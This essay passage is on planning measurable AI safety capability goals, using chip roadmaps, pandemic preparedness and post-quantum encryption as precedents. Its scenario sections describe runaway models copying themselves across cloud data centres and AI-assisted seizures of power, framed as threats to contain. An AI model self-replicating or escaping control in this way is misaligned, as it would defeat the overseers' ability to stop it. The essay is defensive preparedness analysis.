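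The planners predicted levels of capability better than the methods for reaching them. In 1987 the lithography group listed X-rays among its options for 0.35-micrometre chips. It did not foresee that an existing ultraviolet method could make features that small, and the industry settled on that method only in 1994. The goal remained usable despite this mistake because it specified the width of the features and left the means open. NATO now tries to set goals for its armoured brigades in the same way.

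The ITRS ended around 2016, when the engineers' association IEEE took over the work under a new name and with a broader scope. Gargini attributes the change to the rise of "fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factories, and of foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. At first, chipmakers released standard processors and memories as fast as they could, and computer makers used whatever was available. Later, the companies designing phones and other devices decided what chips they wanted, so a common timetable for components mattered less.

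Consolidation probably contributed too. As new factories became more expensive, fewer companies could afford them, and each had less to gain from sharing its plans with the others. Frontier AI looks more like the chip industry when the roadmap ended than when it began, with a few leading developers who guard their methods.

### Vaccines, tests and treatments

The 100 Days Mission began in 2021 with recommendations from scientific advisers and experts from the G7, according to an article reposted by the People's Health Movement. It aims to have three things ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat being declared: accurate rapid tests approved for use, a first course of treatment authorised for emergencies, and an authorised vaccine that factories can start making at scale. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months. A supporting goal was to have two antiviral drugs for each high-risk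 virus family ready for mid- or late-stage human trials by 2026.

Governments pay for much of the research, and their regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to use. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, leads the work on vaccines, according to its own strategy manager in Collin-Lefebvre's *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security*. Companies develop and manufacture most of the products. A small independent secretariat brings these parties together and reviews progress every year.

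Nobody can find out whether the world would meet a 100-day goal until a pandemic threatens, so in the meantime the secretariat keeps a scorecard. For 13 viruses, from Ebola to H5N1 bird flu, it tracks research funding, approved products and the number of candidates in human trials. A plan for responding to AI incidents would face the same problem and could also use a scorecard, ideally along with exercises.

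The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the target "is not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later stage of trials since the previous scorecard: one each for Ebola and Rift Valley fever into phase 2, and one for mpox into phase 3. A year earlier, the secretariat had counted only six new approvals for tests and one for a treatment, according to Health Policy Watch's *World is Unprepared for Next Global Pandemic*. The secretariat now describes the supply of new antivirals as thin, with few reaching mid-stage trials, so the 2026 goal of two per virus family looks out of reach.

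The main problem is that a company cannot sell much of a vaccine for a disease that hardly anyone has yet. In financial year 2024, the US government was the largest funder of research on ten of the 13 viruses. Industry had overtaken it on mpox and H5N1, which both had ongoing outbreaks. Developers also dropped several drug candidates, including remdesivir and favipiravir, because outbreaks had waned or the companies had changed strategy.

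A purchase guarantee is supposed to fix this. If governments promise to buy at least ten million tests at $3 each, provided the tests work, a company knows it can earn $30 million and can decide whether development is worth the cost. Five years into the mission, the secretariat still recommends that governments include such volume guarantees in their purchasing policies for tests, and it describes market incentives for test developers as weak. This suggests that the guarantees are too rare or too small.

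Public money has had more influence, but it is unreliable. Between 2023 and 2024, research funding fell by 18 percent for COVID-19 and by 29 percent for the other viruses that the scorecard was already tracking. Spending on H5N1 was only about $50 million, roughly what the world had spent on the related coronaviruses SARS and MERS before COVID-19. But funding rose by 21 percent for platform technologies, which developers can adapt to many diseases, including unknown ones.

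Those figures predate the cuts of 2025. In August 2025 the US agency BARDA, which pays for medical defences against pandemics and attacks, terminated 22 projects based on mRNA, the technology behind two of the main COVID-19 vaccines. It valued them at $500 million, though this was probably the most the contracts could have been worth. One government's change of policy could do so much damage because the plan had never set what other governments would pay.

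The mission's supporters have nevertheless prepared a coalition for developing antivirals, and Rwanda has adapted the scorecard to its own national plan for 2026 to 2040. But there is still no named party accountable for meeting the 100-day goal. The secretariat is due to close in March 2027 and is still looking for someone to take over the scorecard. AI safety plans should have a reviewer that lasts at least as long as their goals.

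### Encryption

Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without sharing one beforehand. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, because it would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster. Nobody has built one yet, but spies can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once one exists, so information that must stay secret for 20 years is already at risk.

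The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that should be hard for both ordinary and quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, finalised three principal standards for it in August 2024, as Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption* reports. Organisations then had to find and replace every use of the old methods.

The United States has set the strictest dates. Its earlier policy was to complete the move by 2035, according to Mondaq's *Twin Executive Orders Seek To Spur Quantum Leap In Technology And Cybersecurity*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave federal agencies less time for their most important systems (White House, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). They must use the new standards for agreeing keys by the end of 2030, and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued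 a piece of software, by the end of 2031. Da Pieve (2026) of the European Commission explains that signatures are more complex but less urgent, because a forger has to attack in real time and gains nothing by storing messages for later.

These are proper capability goals because they specify a party (each agency), a measure (the share of its most important systems that use the new standards), a level (all of them) and a date. Each agency also had 30 days to name an official responsible for the move.

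The order influences companies through government purchasing. It gives officials until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring "covered contractors" to meet the standards by the end of 2030. Separate rules apply to national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these systems must resist quantum attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Suppliers are unlikely to keep a weaker version of a product for other customers, so a rule for government purchases can also change what many other customers buy.

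The order does not define a covered contractor, according to Mondaq's *The Next Frontier Of Quantum Innovation* (2026). It sets no deadline for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, unless they are government contractors. It offers the others help with planning instead.

Britain relies on advice to move organisations to post-quantum encryption. In *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*, the National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations to find what needs replacing and write a plan by 2028, make the most important upgrades by 2031 and finish by 2035. It expects many smaller businesses to receive the new encryption through routine updates from their suppliers.

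The European Union's June 2025 roadmap makes recommendations to member states, which would have to impose any duties on companies themselves. According to the European Commission, states should start moving to quantum-safe encryption by the end of 2026 and protect critical infrastructure by the end of 2030. By 2035 they should have converted as many systems as is practically feasible. Reuters' *Italy working to meet year-end deadline for quantum-safe migration strategy, sources say* (2026) reported that in early December 2026 Italy was still working on the national strategy it needed for the first deadline.

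The move to post-quantum encryption is well ahead of all these dates by one measure, the share of traffic already protected. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that post-quantum encryption already protected 73 percent of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, put the figure for internet traffic in Britain at about 70 percent.

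The likely reason for this is that a few companies control the browsers and networks most people use, so when they change a default setting, the change reaches millions of users. Government deadlines can't explain much of it, because the main ones are still at least four years away. The percentages also overstate progress, because they measure traffic, which is the easy part, and leave out machinery, old internal software and devices whose owners cannot update them.

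### December 2026

AI then made the threat less predictable. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company used its model Claude Mythos Preview in July to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method not yet in use. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new NIST standards. The attack is nowhere near practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (the observable universe contains fewer than 2³⁰⁰ atoms) would fall well short of what it needs, Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer who helped review it, told ITPro (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

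Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that sets encryption rules for national security systems, urged the owners, operators and vendors of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. It asked owners to inventory the encryption they use, write the new standards into purchase requirements and plan to replace hardware where necessary, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Some devices have the old methods built in and cannot be updated after purchase. In a joint statement with two other US bodies, the NSA said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for faster upgrades, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to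 beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026).

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI explained part of the urgency. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet. The discoveries are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, and they do not weaken the new standards. The companies had told the US government and are keeping the details secret. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that they also brought forward their own move to post-quantum encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

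No law required the companies to do this. Even if the contractor rule ends up covering them, it won't require compliance until the end of 2030, more than three years after their own July 2027 target. They knew more about the danger than almost anyone, and their own systems were exposed to it, including the files that hold their model weights. They would also have looked foolish if they had urged everyone else to hurry but hadn't done so themselves. The pledge as reported doesn't define a critical system or provide for an outside check, so the public may have to rely on the companies' own account of whether they met the target.

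European authorities moved more slowly. Britain's agency kept its dates and stressed the most important work due by January 2031. The European Commission also announced no change, according to Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, though a law it proposed in November would let it impose binding deadlines if code-breaking improves or member states fall behind. Germany's cybersecurity agency warned that further advances could force organisations to shorten their timetables considerably.

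Keeping the dates was defensible, because a rushed replacement can introduce new weaknesses and European officials may have known less than the Americans about what the companies had found. But all of these timetables were based on guesses about when a quantum computer would arrive, whereas the new danger came from AI systems doing mathematics.

The November papers also showed that the replacement standards might one day need replacing. Both the NSA and the British agency therefore ask for "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one encryption method for another quickly. That would be a better capability goal than adopting any particular standard, because it would still make sense if the current algorithm turned out to be weak. A government could ask a company to show that it can replace an algorithm across its main systems within, say, 30 days.

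### Safety work that brings in no revenue

Governments could fairly easily get some safety capabilities from developers by similar means. Developers already have a reason to protect their model weights, which are enormously expensive to produce, and governments can refuse to buy from developers that fail to protect them. But a developer has little reason to consider the harm that a stolen model could do to other people, so it will probably choose less security than a state would.

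Sharing costs should work best for test methods. Every developer needs reliable ways to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and few customers choose a model because its maker has better tests. Developers and AI security institutes could form working groups, set dated goals for what tests should be able to measure, and mark in red the goals nobody knows how to reach. The developers would have to discuss some dangerous model capabilities with their rivals, which is more sensitive than agreeing on a wafer size. They would also need to avoid discussing prices and release dates, which could cause trouble under competition law.

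Tools that let rivals verify each other's claims have few natural buyers apart from governments. States could guarantee to buy a device that proves which model a data centre is running, provided it passed an agreed test. Such a guarantee works only if the buyer can describe success in advance. Nobody can yet do this for alignment, so governments would have to pay for the research itself and accept that much of it may fail. The research would also need several funders, each paying a fixed share, or it could end as suddenly as BARDA's mRNA projects did.

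Procurement rules also work only on a company that wants the contract more than the government wants the product, and with frontier AI the government may want the product more. A defence ministry that depends on one of three or four leading models will find it hard to reject all of them.

None of the three plans asked a company to hold back a product it could sell. Chipmakers sold smaller chips, drug companies hoped to sell vaccines, and software companies sold much the same products with different encryption. An AI developer that delays a model for two months of extra testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, and governments are unlikely to compensate it. The developer could accept the delay much more easily if a law or an agreement imposed it on the rival too.

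## From threat assessment to a list of needed capabilities

The first two stages of the planning cycle, threat assessment and requirements, produce a list of what a group must be able to do. Governments usually start by ranking risks by likelihood and harm. That works better for floods than for frontier AI, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Planners can instead imagine many crises and ask what a government would need in each one. This approach produces a more useful list, but it does not show how much to spend on each item, and the first serious trial of the approach for AI was small.

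### Which threats to assess

Zelikow and colleagues, who proposed the Coalition for AI Defense, sort the threats into two kinds. The first is hostile use, meaning what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models possible. The second is loss of control of a highly capable but misaligned model.

Possible hostile use is a much broader subject than the safety of products on sale. A hostile state could train a model on its own military or police data, for purposes no company has considered. To find out what such a model could do, governments may have to build dangerous models themselves, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous pathogens. They would also learn what signs to look for that someone else is building one.

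A dangerous model built for study could escape or be obtained by people who would misuse it. Zelikow and colleagues would regulate this work as strictly as research on the most extreme biological hazards, but they describe attempts to improve oversight of risky biological research as disappointing, even in the United States. A government should probably have secure facilities running before it builds such a model.

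Companies have little commercial reason to study threats unrelated to their products, and they lack access to secret intelligence, so governments need their own means of evaluation. Governments need enough expertise to judge the quality of a developer's tests, but they don't have to repeat every one. In 2024, almost all AI security institutes were still short of money.

The essay advises the US government and its allies, and its two categories leave out the danger that people in their own countries, in government or at a company, could use AI to seize power. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists this danger, as "power concentration", among its four classes of threat, along with loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. An alliance of governments would have an obvious motive to leave it out,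 which is a good reason to let outsiders contribute to the threat assessment.

Much of the information needed for an assessment is public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an expert panel that the British government set up, summarises research on what AI systems can do and what could go wrong. The panel has involved China as well as Western countries, so rival governments could use its findings as a common starting point. Mengesha and colleagues used the report as one source for their four classes. But a summary of worldwide research can't establish how exposed a particular country is, which of its agencies would have to act, or what those agencies lack.

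The British AI Security Institute's reports are more specific and give evidence of what a given model can do now, such as Claude Mythos's skill at hacking. An assessor still has to work out who would use that skill, against whom, and whether the target's defences would hold.

It helps if the assessor has answered those questions before the test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decision the test is meant to inform. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system and is worried that software developers who work at critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, might use the system to attack their workplace from inside. These developers already know how to program and know the plant, so testing whether the AI could teach them either would be of little use. But they may not know how to move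 from one computer to the next inside the network while running malicious code. The dangerous level of capability could then be producing code that does this with a high probability of evading standard security software. A threat assessment that warned only of "AI-enabled cyberattacks" would not give testers anything this specific to measure.

### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

Britain has one of the most developed systems for ranking risks. Its National Security Risk Assessment is secret, but the government publishes a version called the National Risk Register. For each risk, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version, and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Panels of experts then challenge the result. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) reports 95 risks. A pandemic caused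 by an unknown pathogen is near the top, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent.

The scores depend on how far ahead officials look. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the British assessment for excluding emerging risks more than two years away. An earlier edition of the public register covered two years, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*. In the House of Lords, the astronomer Lord Rees objected that two years was too short for threats that grow every year, such as engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks, and suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

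The current method assesses malicious risks over two years, and accidents and natural hazards over five. Hostile use of AI would therefore get two years, while an accidental loss of control would presumably get five. The UK government justifies the shorter period on the grounds that malicious threats change much more quickly. That is a good reason to update the assessment often, but not to look less far ahead, because a safety capability may take more than two years to build. Britain used to have a separate assessment of national security risks that looked 20 years ahead. It merged this with a five-year assessment of domestic emergencies in 2019, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*.

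Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment also leaves out anything with a likelihood below about one in 100,000 a year. Some forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe well above that threshold. But experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when powerful AI will arrive, so officials could defend almost any score.

Even a risk that clears the floor can fall into a very broad band. The lowest band on the published scale covers any likelihood below 0.2 percent. For a malicious risk, that means 0.2 percent over two years, or about one in 1,000 a year. If the floor is one in 100,000, two risks in that band could differ in likelihood by a factor of 100.

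Planning can go wrong even when threats are ranked correctly, as it did with pandemic flu in Britain. Pandemic flu was at the top of British risk assessments from 2005 until COVID-19 arrived, so officials were right to rank the danger of a pandemic highly. They told the health secretary who took office in July 2018 that there was a 3 percent chance of a flu pandemic in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths.

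The UK had prepared for a flu pandemic, and its plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread COVID-19. According to NHS Providers (2024), the inquiry criticised planners for relying too much on one scenario and for concentrating on coping with the effects of the disease when they could have tried to stop it spreading. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) concedes that the worst-case scenario had been based on influenza, and reports that planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread.

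Planners could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose a government ranks AI-assisted cyberattacks as its greatest danger and prepares for criminals who demand a ransom. It trains negotiators, traces payments and arranges for foreign police to make arrests. If the attacker is instead a model acting without human direction, most of that preparation will be useless.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its risk assessment method, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for one risk, and plans to make changes from 2027. The UK government (2025) also began work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to assess the impact of a broader range of scenarios and the country's ability to respond to them.

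The register covers "acute" risks, which are sudden events such as floods, but the government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a slow-moving problem like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. Departments must still show how AI could worsen acute risks, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in February a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government already treats AI as a chronic risk and that the technology ministry keeps a separate register of AI risks.

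The edition published in July still treated AI as a chronic risk. That makes sense for lost jobs or declining trust in the news, but a model that copies itself out of a laboratory would be an emergency, and officials might have only hours to respond.

Britain also assesses what it can do. Its National Capabilities Assessment covers 23 response capabilities, and in 2026 it included, for the first time, a dedicated "red team" whose job is to attack the assumptions behind a plan. The assessment measures preparedness against reasonable worst-case scenarios, according to the Cabinet Office, so it will probably miss anything those scenarios leave out.

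General preparations would still help in many AI crises. The government plans for consequences that different emergencies share, such as a loss of essential services. A hospital whose computers have failed needs much the same help whether an AI model or a power cut is responsible. But planning for the consequences does nothing to stop the model, a step that has no equivalent in a flood.

### Planning for many scenarios

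Mengesha and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce propose a method that doesn't require estimates of likelihood. They borrow it from decision making under deep uncertainty, a field in which people look for choices that work acceptably in many possible futures rather than the best choice for the most likely one. Dutch flood planners and American defence planners have used similar methods.

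The team started with a library of scenarios. To avoid collecting variations on one story, it chose three yes-or-no questions for each class of threat and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers.

| Class of threat | Questions that separate the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Are only a few actors able to use the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
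| Power concentration | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is that actor authorised to use the AI for this purpose? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Are only a few actors able to use the AI? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? Are only a few actors able to use the AI? Does the AI act without human approval? |

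Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations. In the cyberattack class, one combination is an intended attack by one of a few actors with access, with a human approving each step. Another is an unintended attack by a widely available model that acts alone. A planner who thought only of hackers would probably miss the second. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team preferred the more severe ones.

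Four classes with eight combinations each should give 32 scenarios, but the paper mentions 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations seem to be empty.

The team then lists what a government might need to do. It writes each safety capability as a function and a target, such as "contain × deployment", which means stopping people from using a model that is already in service. Other targets include computing power, the models themselves and infrastructure. The full list has 65 pairs. Planners have to name both an action and its target, so "AI resilience" could not go on the list.

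Next, raters consider each safety capability in each scenario. They answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time, without having prepared?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, or without other measures that depend on it?

A "no" to the second question is a reason to start building, since the government could not put the capability together during the crisis.

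Raters also give two scores from 1 to 3, one for effectiveness (E) and one for externalities (X). For effectiveness, 1 means the capability makes no difference and 3 means it changes the course of the crisis. Externalities are the harm done by using the capability, where 1 means using it takes only money and effort, and 3 means the harm lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger. Each scenario has a severity score (S), where 1 is a national crisis, 2 is a global catastrophe and 3 is a threat to humanity's existence.

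The timing of an action can change all these answers. An order to shut down a data centre is no use before anyone knows that a dangerous model is running there, and little use once the model has copied itself to a hundred other data centres. Raters therefore go through the scenario step by step and stop at the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action would reach its target.

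Finally, a government chooses a decision rule, which reflects what it cares about most. A safety capability scores one point for every scenario in which it meets the rule's conditions, and its priority is its total score divided by the number of scenarios.

| Rule | When a safety capability counts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps and does no severe harm | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 |
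| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm | E = 3, X ≤ 2 |
| Do-no-harm | It helps and costs only money and effort | E ≥ 2, X = 1 |
| Load-bearing | It helps and has no substitute | N = yes, E ≥ 2 |
| Worst-case | It helps and has no substitute in a threat to humanity's existence | N = yes, E ≥ 2, S = 3 |

An invented example shows the arithmetic for three safety capabilities and four scenarios. Each pair of numbers gives effectiveness, then externalities, and a dash means the capability does not apply.

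| Safety capability | Ransomware shuts hospitals | A model copies itself to rented computers | Terrorists design a virus with AI | Officials use AI to seize power | No-regret score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise × agencies | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Cut off × computing power | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | – | 3, 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Restore × hospital networks | 3, 1 | – | – | – | 1 of 4 |

Mobilising agencies helps somewhat in the first three crises but fails in the fourth, because the agencies answer to the officials who are seizing power. Cutting off computing power could be decisive against both the runaway model and the officials. Against the officials, however, it would also shut down services in other countries that use the same data centres, so its externality score of 3 breaks the rule. Mobilising agencies scores 3/4 = 0.75, and the other two options score 0.25 each.

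The decisive-only rule reverses the order. Mobilising agencies never scores 3 for effectiveness, so it falls to zero, while the other two stay at 0.25. Both rules are reasonable, because a government that wants something useful in most crises should organise its agencies but will still need a way to end the worst crises.

None of the five rules uses the deployable gate, so a safety capability could rank first even if the government could improvise it on the day it was needed. Before they spend money on a capability, planners should check separately whether the government could improvise it.

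### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of their 65 safety capabilities, with at most two members of the research team rating each one. They rightly treat the rankings as tentative.

All but one of the 13 capabilities would need preparation, because in most scenarios a government could not improvise them in time. The team paired each capability with each scenario and judged whether the government would need it but be unable to improvise it. This was true of 62 percent of pairings for loss of control, 57 percent for power concentration, 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible, since governments already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres, but few have anyone whose job is to stop a runaway model.

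Two kinds of coordination, mobilising a government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The paper suggests that if this holds up, a government could start work before settling how cautious to be or how likely each danger is.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the rules overlap. Four of the five accept anything that helps at least partly, so similar rankings are not very surprising. Under the stricter decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions met the conditions in only one of the 28 scenarios (4 percent), while "contain × deployment" rose to nine (32 percent) and came first. Counting scenarios also tends to favour coordination, because it helps a little in almost every scenario.

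Still, the advice that follows from the result is sensible and inexpensive to follow. The paper recommends that governments decide in advance which institution would lead in each type of AI crisis, and check whether they have working contacts with developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. Chatham House, a British policy institute, found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, though they would have been more useful if built beforehand.

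In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 safety capabilities indispensable. If that is right, a government with 11 of the 12 might have almost no protection. It could detect the model, know whom to call and have the legal power to act, but still fail because it cannot reach the computers. This is a problem for any ranking that scores safety capabilities one at a time, because a planner who funds the top five might get parts of different responses without completing any of them.

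However, the number 12 may be too high. The definition of "necessary" includes anything on which other measures depend, so one indispensable action can make all its prerequisites indispensable. A larger panel might also find more substitutes.

In these results, nine of the 13 safety capabilities were useful in scenarios of global catastrophe. The other four were needed only for threats to humanity's existence, and all were forms of containment, covering computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. A government that wanted to guard against extinction could start with those four.

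One power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", yielded no indispensable safety capability. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly every mental task. Either the list of 13 capabilities omits something important or an emergency response doesn't suit this problem. If one developer or country is steadily pulling ahead, there may never be a point at which officials can declare a crisis.

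To complete the matrix with 28 scenarios, raters would have to judge 1,820 pairings, most of them on several criteria, and more than one person should judge each pairing. The team also tried using language models to turn written assessments into ratings. This could save experts a lot of time, but someone would first have to check the models' ratings against those of experts. Experts' own ratings are informed guesses for actions that no government has attempted.

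### How the choice of scenarios skews the list

In the 2000s, US officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to derive a Target Capabilities List, which the Department of Homeland Security published in 2007. The list was meant to cover every kind of emergency. But 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that this tilted the list towards terrorism and away from other dangers. The scenarios also stayed the same for years and continued to shape the list after the threats had changed.

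In the invented example, suppose the planners have recently lived through a hospital attack and add four more scenarios like it, with the same ratings. Restoring hospital networks now passes the no-regret rule in five of the eight scenarios, so its score rises from 0.25 to 0.63. Cutting off computing power still passes in only one, so its score falls from 0.25 to 0.13. The scores change even though nobody has learned anything new about either danger or changed a rating.

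Adding those four scenarios has the same effect as treating the hospital attack as five times as likely as each of the others, so the method still depends on implicit judgments of likelihood. If planners don't assign weights, each scenario counts equally, and whoever chooses the scenarios also sets the weights. The paper acknowledges this. Its yes-or-no questions improve on the American list by making the choice visible, so that a critic can point to a missing question or an empty combination.

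The questions still reflect the team's own view of the world. Giving each class eight combinations means that an AI-assisted coup counts for about as much as all AI-assisted cyberattacks, although cyberattacks are already common. The library's scenarios also tend to assume fast progress. When the team compared them with five possible worlds for 2030 described by the Government Office for Science, every scenario fitted at least two, but most fitted better in a world where AI "takes off" than in one called "Slow Burn". A government that expects slow progress would find much of the resulting list unnecessary.

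Planners could reduce the problem by asking people who disagree to write scenarios separately, then checking which safety capabilities stay near the top with every set. They could also try different weights. In the example, mobilising agencies comes first under the no-regret rule with either four scenarios or eight, so planners can start on it before they agree on how common hospital attacks will be. They still need to argue about likelihood before choosing between hospital networks and computing power.

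An alliance should probably use scenarios to list the capabilities it needs and rough likelihoods to divide the budget among them. Scenarios are better at revealing capabilities that nobody has thought to prepare. Likelihoods matter for the budget because money spent on one danger is not available for another, and a finance minister will reasonably ask why a hypothetical coup deserves as much as a type of attack that happens every week. A range is enough to answer that question. If a safety capability seems worth building whether the chance of needing it is 1 percent or 20 percent, the alliance does not need a more precise estimate.

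### From a ranked list to requirements

Mengesha and colleagues identify what a government would need and leave what it already has to a separate audit. Allies could share most of the work of identifying needs, because the scenarios draw only on published sources, so governments can exchange them freely, and the list of functions is much the same for every country. The audit will differ by country. For example, a government can cut off computing power far more easily if the computers are on its own territory, and little of the world's AI computing power is in Europe. A European group that listed this capability would have to rely on the United States for most of it.

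Besides a function and a target, planners need to specify how much is enough, which they can do by putting numbers in the scenario. If a runaway model needs six hours to copy itself from one cloud company to another, being able to shut it down within a day is nearly useless. The group would need to find the model, reach the right person at the company and stop the machines in less than six hours, even at night or on a public holiday. If another plausible scenario allows only one hour, the planners must decide whether to pay for the faster response or accept being unprepared for that case.

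## Writing goals that can be measured

A requirement such as "be able to contain a runaway AI model" becomes a capability goal when planners specify who must meet it, how it will be measured, what level is required and by what date. The measure and the level cause most of the problems. Planners usually can't observe what they care about, so they measure something close to it. The people they judge then have a reason to improve their scores instead of the thing itself.

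Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how to turn a broad aim into something testable. They start with the claim that an AI system can't help cyberattackers, which nobody can prove directly. They divide it into specific threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target, such as an amateur who uses the system to find weaknesses in a power grid. For each threat they choose practice tasks, until they reach a claim that evidence can settle, such as that the system scored no higher on those tasks than a cybersecurity apprentice. This works only if the list of threats is complete and the tasks resemble real attacks, so they write both assumptions into the argument, where critics can challenge them. A capability goal likewise needs to state what its measure leaves out.

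### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Suppose an alliance is planning for a runaway model that would take six hours to reach a second cloud company, so it wants each member to be able to contain the model within five (both figures are invented). The alliance could measure an input, an output or an outcome.

| Measure | Example | What it rewards | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Spend $20 million a year on a response team of 40 people | Finding money and hiring | Whether the team can stop anything |
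| Output | Shut down a test model at a cloud company within five hours, in an unannounced exercise | Practice, working contacts and clear legal authority | Whether a real model would behave like the test model |
| Outcome | Keep damage from AI incidents below $50 million a year | Anything that prevents harm | Luck, and incidents that nobody noticed or reported |

Inputs are the easiest goals to check, but also the easiest to meet without achieving anything useful. A government could hire all 40 people and never give them the right to enter a data centre. Outcomes can mislead because serious incidents are rare, so a country with no team might report no damage for years. A country that improved its monitoring would also find more incidents and look worse.

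An output measure is therefore best for most AI safety goals, and NATO similarly now asks for effects instead of numbers of tanks. The alliance should still track inputs as an early warning, since a team with no budget in the first year is unlikely to be ready in the third. It should also record outcomes, because they are the only evidence of whether the exercises prepare anyone for a real incident.

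### The FEMA sentence

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) asks communities to write their targets as a task, a quantity and a time limit, for example evacuating 5,000 people within 12 hours of a flood warning. Communities have set targets under FEMA's guide since 2012, and according to FEMA (2020), the guide's third edition introduced standard wording for them. The national assessment uses the same wording as states, territories, tribes and the cities in one of FEMA's grant programmes, according to FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment*. The shared wording makes local and national targets much easier to compare than if one city counted ambulances and another counted patients.

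An alliance has to add the responsible party and a delivery date to the sentence. The party is obvious when a town writes its own target. The date is needed because FEMA's time limit covers how quickly the town must act in an emergency, and the alliance also needs to know when each member will be able to act that quickly. The three AI safety goals below illustrate this form, but no government or developer has adopted them.

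- **Containment:** By 31 December 2028, State A can stop every known copy of a runaway model, on up to 10,000 chips at three cloud companies, within five hours of a confirmed alert at any time of day.
- **Testing:** By 30 June 2028, State B's AI security institute can complete the agreed tests for hacking and biological weapons skills on two frontier models at once, within ten working days of getting access.
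- **Misuse:** By 31 December 2027, Developer C can search 90 days of its records for a pattern of misuse that another developer has reported, and block the matching accounts, within 24 hours.

The quantities in a goal matter as much as the deadlines. An institute that can test one model in ten days may need twenty days to test two, and in April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released major models only 16 days apart. Someone should also check the wording for loopholes. State A could meet the containment goal by stopping the three copies it knew about while missing a fourth, so the alliance would need a separate goal for finding copies.

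### Where the level comes from

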